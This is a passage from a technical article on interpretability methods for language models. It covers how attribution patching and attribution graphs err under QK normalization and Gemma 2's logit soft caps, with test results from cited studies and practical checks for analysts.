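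Integrated gradients avoid most of this problem. With ten evenly spaced points on the path between scores of 60 and 0, the estimate is -2.4, compared with an actual value of -2.9.

QK normalization can hide an effect even before the softmax is involved. The gradient ∇s of a normalized score is always at right angles to the key, so the estimated effect of replacing a key k with k' is

∇s · (k' - k) = ∇s · k'.

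When a key is patched before QK normalization, the gradient estimate of the change in its attention score omits the old key's match with the query. In a head of size 128 with unit gains, a key with a cosine of 0.99 to the query scores 11.2. Replacing it with a key at right angles to both the query and the old key lowers the score to 0, but the estimated change is zero.

The estimate is much better in the opposite direction, where the matching key is patched in to replace the mismatched one. The gradient at the mismatched key correctly predicts a rise of 11.2 if the two keys are equally long, but it predicts twice the true rise if the matching key is twice as long. Nanda's method takes its gradient in the corrupted run, which often has the mismatched key, so it tends to work in the better direction. However, a mismatched key may also receive very little attention, and the softmax factor can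 then hide the effect. Running the estimate in both directions takes little compute and can find components that one direction misses.

### Gradient estimates tested against patching

In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) compared gradient estimates with real patches in several models, including two sizes of Gemma 2. Their metric was the log probability of the correct next token. For the five components with the largest real effects, they measured the average error of the estimates as a percentage of the range of real effects.

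They also tested a correction that adds the second-order term of the Taylor expansion, ½ δ^T H δ, where δ is the change in the activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives. For large changes, they split δ into several steps and apply the correction to each. The table gives the error of plain attribution patching, then the error with a five-step correction. The name task is indirect object identification with the names swapped. In the factual task, a random token replaces one token of the prompt.

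| Model | Name task | Factual task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 18.1% → 3.0% | not reported |
| Pythia-410M | 22.3% → 18.0% | 68.7% → 64.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.8% → 2.9% | 41.6% → 32.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8% → 3.5% | 53.2% → 48.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 16.5% → 6.6% | 51.7% → 40.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | not reported | 60.8% → 56.9% |

Gemma 2 is not an outlier, so the caps are probably not the main source of error in these tasks. The evidence is fairly weak because the models differ in much more than their caps, and Zhang and Wang did not test Gemma 2 with the caps removed. In Gemma 2 2B, integrated gradients with ten steps did about as well as the correction, with errors of 6.6% and 40.6%.

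Zhang and Wang also report an error of only 7.4% for Gemma 2 2B on comparing two-digit numbers, which the correction reduces to 0.6%. But they say the task is incompatible with their setup because Gemma's tokenizer splits these numbers into several tokens, so this result is best left out of any comparison.

Dividing the size of the second-order term by the size of the first-order estimate helps identify unreliable estimates. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 on this ratio flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged components had such errors. In the Gemma 2 example above, the ratio is about 10, so the component would be flagged, but the one-step correction would still give only about -0.00016 because the second derivative is tiny too. Patching a flagged component directly is therefore more reliable than using the corrected estimate.

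Tanyel and Ayvaz's comparison of Gemma 2 with and without its output cap isolates the cap's effect better, though only for gradients at the final residual stream. They also found that estimates from the gradient at the start of the path and the gradient at its midpoint erred in opposite directions in 51 of 52 Gemma 2 tasks that used each prompt pair in both directions. Combining the two estimates by Simpson's rule, with twice as much weight on the midpoint, took little compute and came closer to the real effect than either estimate alone in all but three tasks across all their models. One of the exceptions was in Gemma 2.

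Another option is to change the backward pass. *RelP* (2025) introduces relevance patching, which correlated better with real patches than attribution patching did on indirect object identification in eight models, including Gemma 2 2B. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) explains that the method keeps the forward pass but replaces the gradients of elementwise functions. A soft cap is elementwise, so its gradient could be replaced too, for example with the ratio of its output to its input. At a raw logit of 42, this would give a factor of 0.63 instead of 0.22. Large logits would then no longer almost erase the signal, but the modified gradient would not predict the effect of a small change.

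None of these tests includes Gemma 3 or Qwen3. The Qwen models tested are Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, which have no QK normalization. The problem with replaced keys follows from the math, but its size in practice is still unmeasured.

### What attribution graphs leave out

An attribution graph traces a prediction back through interpretable features. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) build these graphs with transcoders, auxiliary networks that approximate the output of a model's MLPs using a small number of active features. For each prompt, they add error terms so that the model with transcoders in place of its MLPs gives exactly the original output. They then hold the attention weights and normalization denominators fixed at their recorded values.

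With these parts fixed, each feature's input is a linear function of earlier features, token embeddings and errors. The weight of an edge is the source feature's activation multiplied by its linear effect on the target. The edges into a feature add up to its input before the activation function, apart from any bias terms.

QK normalization and the attention cap are used only to compute the attention weights, so they don't appear in the edge calculations. An edge through an attention head is as exact in Qwen3 or Gemma 2 as in Llama. But the graph doesn't explain why the head attends where it does. In one example, a model completes an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", and the word "National" has hardly any influence on the output in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mainly affects attention.

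The part missing from an attribution graph is different in modified models. In a normalized head, it includes features that change attention only by lengthening a key. In a capped head, it includes features that raise all scores equally and so flatten the attention. The QK attributions of Kamath and colleagues can be added to a graph. Neuronpedia (2026), a website for exploring model features, now offers graphs with QK tracing from the research group OpenMOSS. An analyst tracing a normalized score still has to choose whether to freeze the vector lengths or recompute them.

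The output cap remains because it lies between the last features and the returned logit. If the graph's target is the raw logit, the incoming edges add up to it exactly. If the target is the capped logit, taking the gradient multiplies every edge into that token by the cap's slope, so the edges no longer add up to the logit.

### circuit-tracer and the output cap

*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) is an open-source library for making attribution graphs. It supports Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. It runs models through TransformerLens by default. A slower option uses NNSight, a library for accessing the internals of Hugging Face models.

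According to its package description, circuit-tracer 0.5.0, published from a fork of the project, adds support for Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. These models require the NNSight option, which is listed there as experimental, but Qwen3 does not. Neither model family needs special treatment of QK normalization in the graph's edges, because the library freezes the attention weights.

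An analyst needs to know whether the library switches Gemma 2's output cap off during attribution and whether it switches the cap back on for interventions, but neither the paper nor the package description mentions the cap.

During attribution, the library first picks as targets the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability, up to a maximum of ten. In an example from Hanna and colleagues, the prompt is about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Gemma 2 gives "Austin" a probability of 0.441 and the runner-up 0.077, and the top five tokens together cover only 65%. If the raw logit of "Austin" were 42, the gap between it and the runner-up would correspond to a raw logit difference of 6.6. Without the cap, "Austin" alone would then exceed 95%, and the graph would have just one target.

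Interventions need the cap because they are meant to show what the model would output. In the same example, Hanna and colleagues suppressed the features for Texas and amplified those for California, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer, with a probability of 0.303. Without the cap, this test could make the change look far more decisive than it would be in Gemma 2.

An analyst can check how an installed version handles attribution by computing a single edge from a feature in the last MLP at the final position, which reaches the logits directly. With the cap off, the feature's edge to token t is the dot product of u_t and the vector the feature writes to the residual stream, divided by r. If the library centres the unembedding, the calculation should use u_t − μ in place of u_t. With the cap on, the edge would be 22% of this value for a token with a raw logit of 42 and 79% for one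 with a raw logit of 15.

### Checks before trusting a result

The first check is to compare the analysis library's output with a reference implementation's, using log probabilities in 32-bit precision so that a missing output cap shows up. It also catches centred unembeddings and badly converted weights. For models with a sliding window, at least one prompt should be longer than the window. TransformerLens keeps the two caps in separate settings. *Introduction to the main tools*, by sckathach, shows both as -1.0 for a Llama model, which has no caps. For Gemma 2, they should be 50 and 30.

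The reference implementation may use an attention kernel that ignores the cap, as some kernels did when Gemma 2 came out. An analyst can check by loading the model with the attention cap set to 1 instead of 50. All scores then lie between -1 and 1, attention becomes nearly uniform, and the output should change drastically. If it doesn't, the kernel isn't applying the cap. Switching the cap off is a less sensitive test, because a cap of 50 hardly changes small scores.

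Recomputing one attention score by hand catches mistakes in the formula. The calculation starts from the residual stream and uses the projection weights, the gains, the rotation and the recorded denominators. Common errors include using per-head denominators for OLMo 2, treating a gain stored as an offset from 1 as the gain itself, and merging the gain into W_Q before computing the query's length. For a query of (1, 1) with gains of 2 and 1, and a key of (1, 0) with unit gains, the correct score is 2.00, but merging the gain first gives 1.26. The test should use a query with unequal coordinates or gains, and positions some distance apart so that a wrong rotation also shows up.

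In direct logit attribution, all components' contributions should add up to the raw logit. A gap points to a missing bias, a wrong denominator or an omitted norm on a layer's output, as in the OLMo 3 reconstruction that was about three times too large. In Gemma 2, the sum matches the returned logit only after the soft cap is applied to the sum.

An analyst can check a gradient estimate of a patch's effect by moving the activation 1% of the way to its patched value, running the model and multiplying the change in the metric by 100. The result should be close to the estimate. If it isn't, the backward pass may be skipping a cap or treating a normalization denominator as fixed. Bfloat16 is too coarse for this test.

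If the gradient matches the effect of a small change, it is correct, but it may still not predict the effect of a full patch. In the example with scores of 60 and 30, a 1% change would have almost no effect, as the gradient predicts. The drop of 2.9 appears only with the full patch, so the components that matter most to a conclusion should get a full patch as well.
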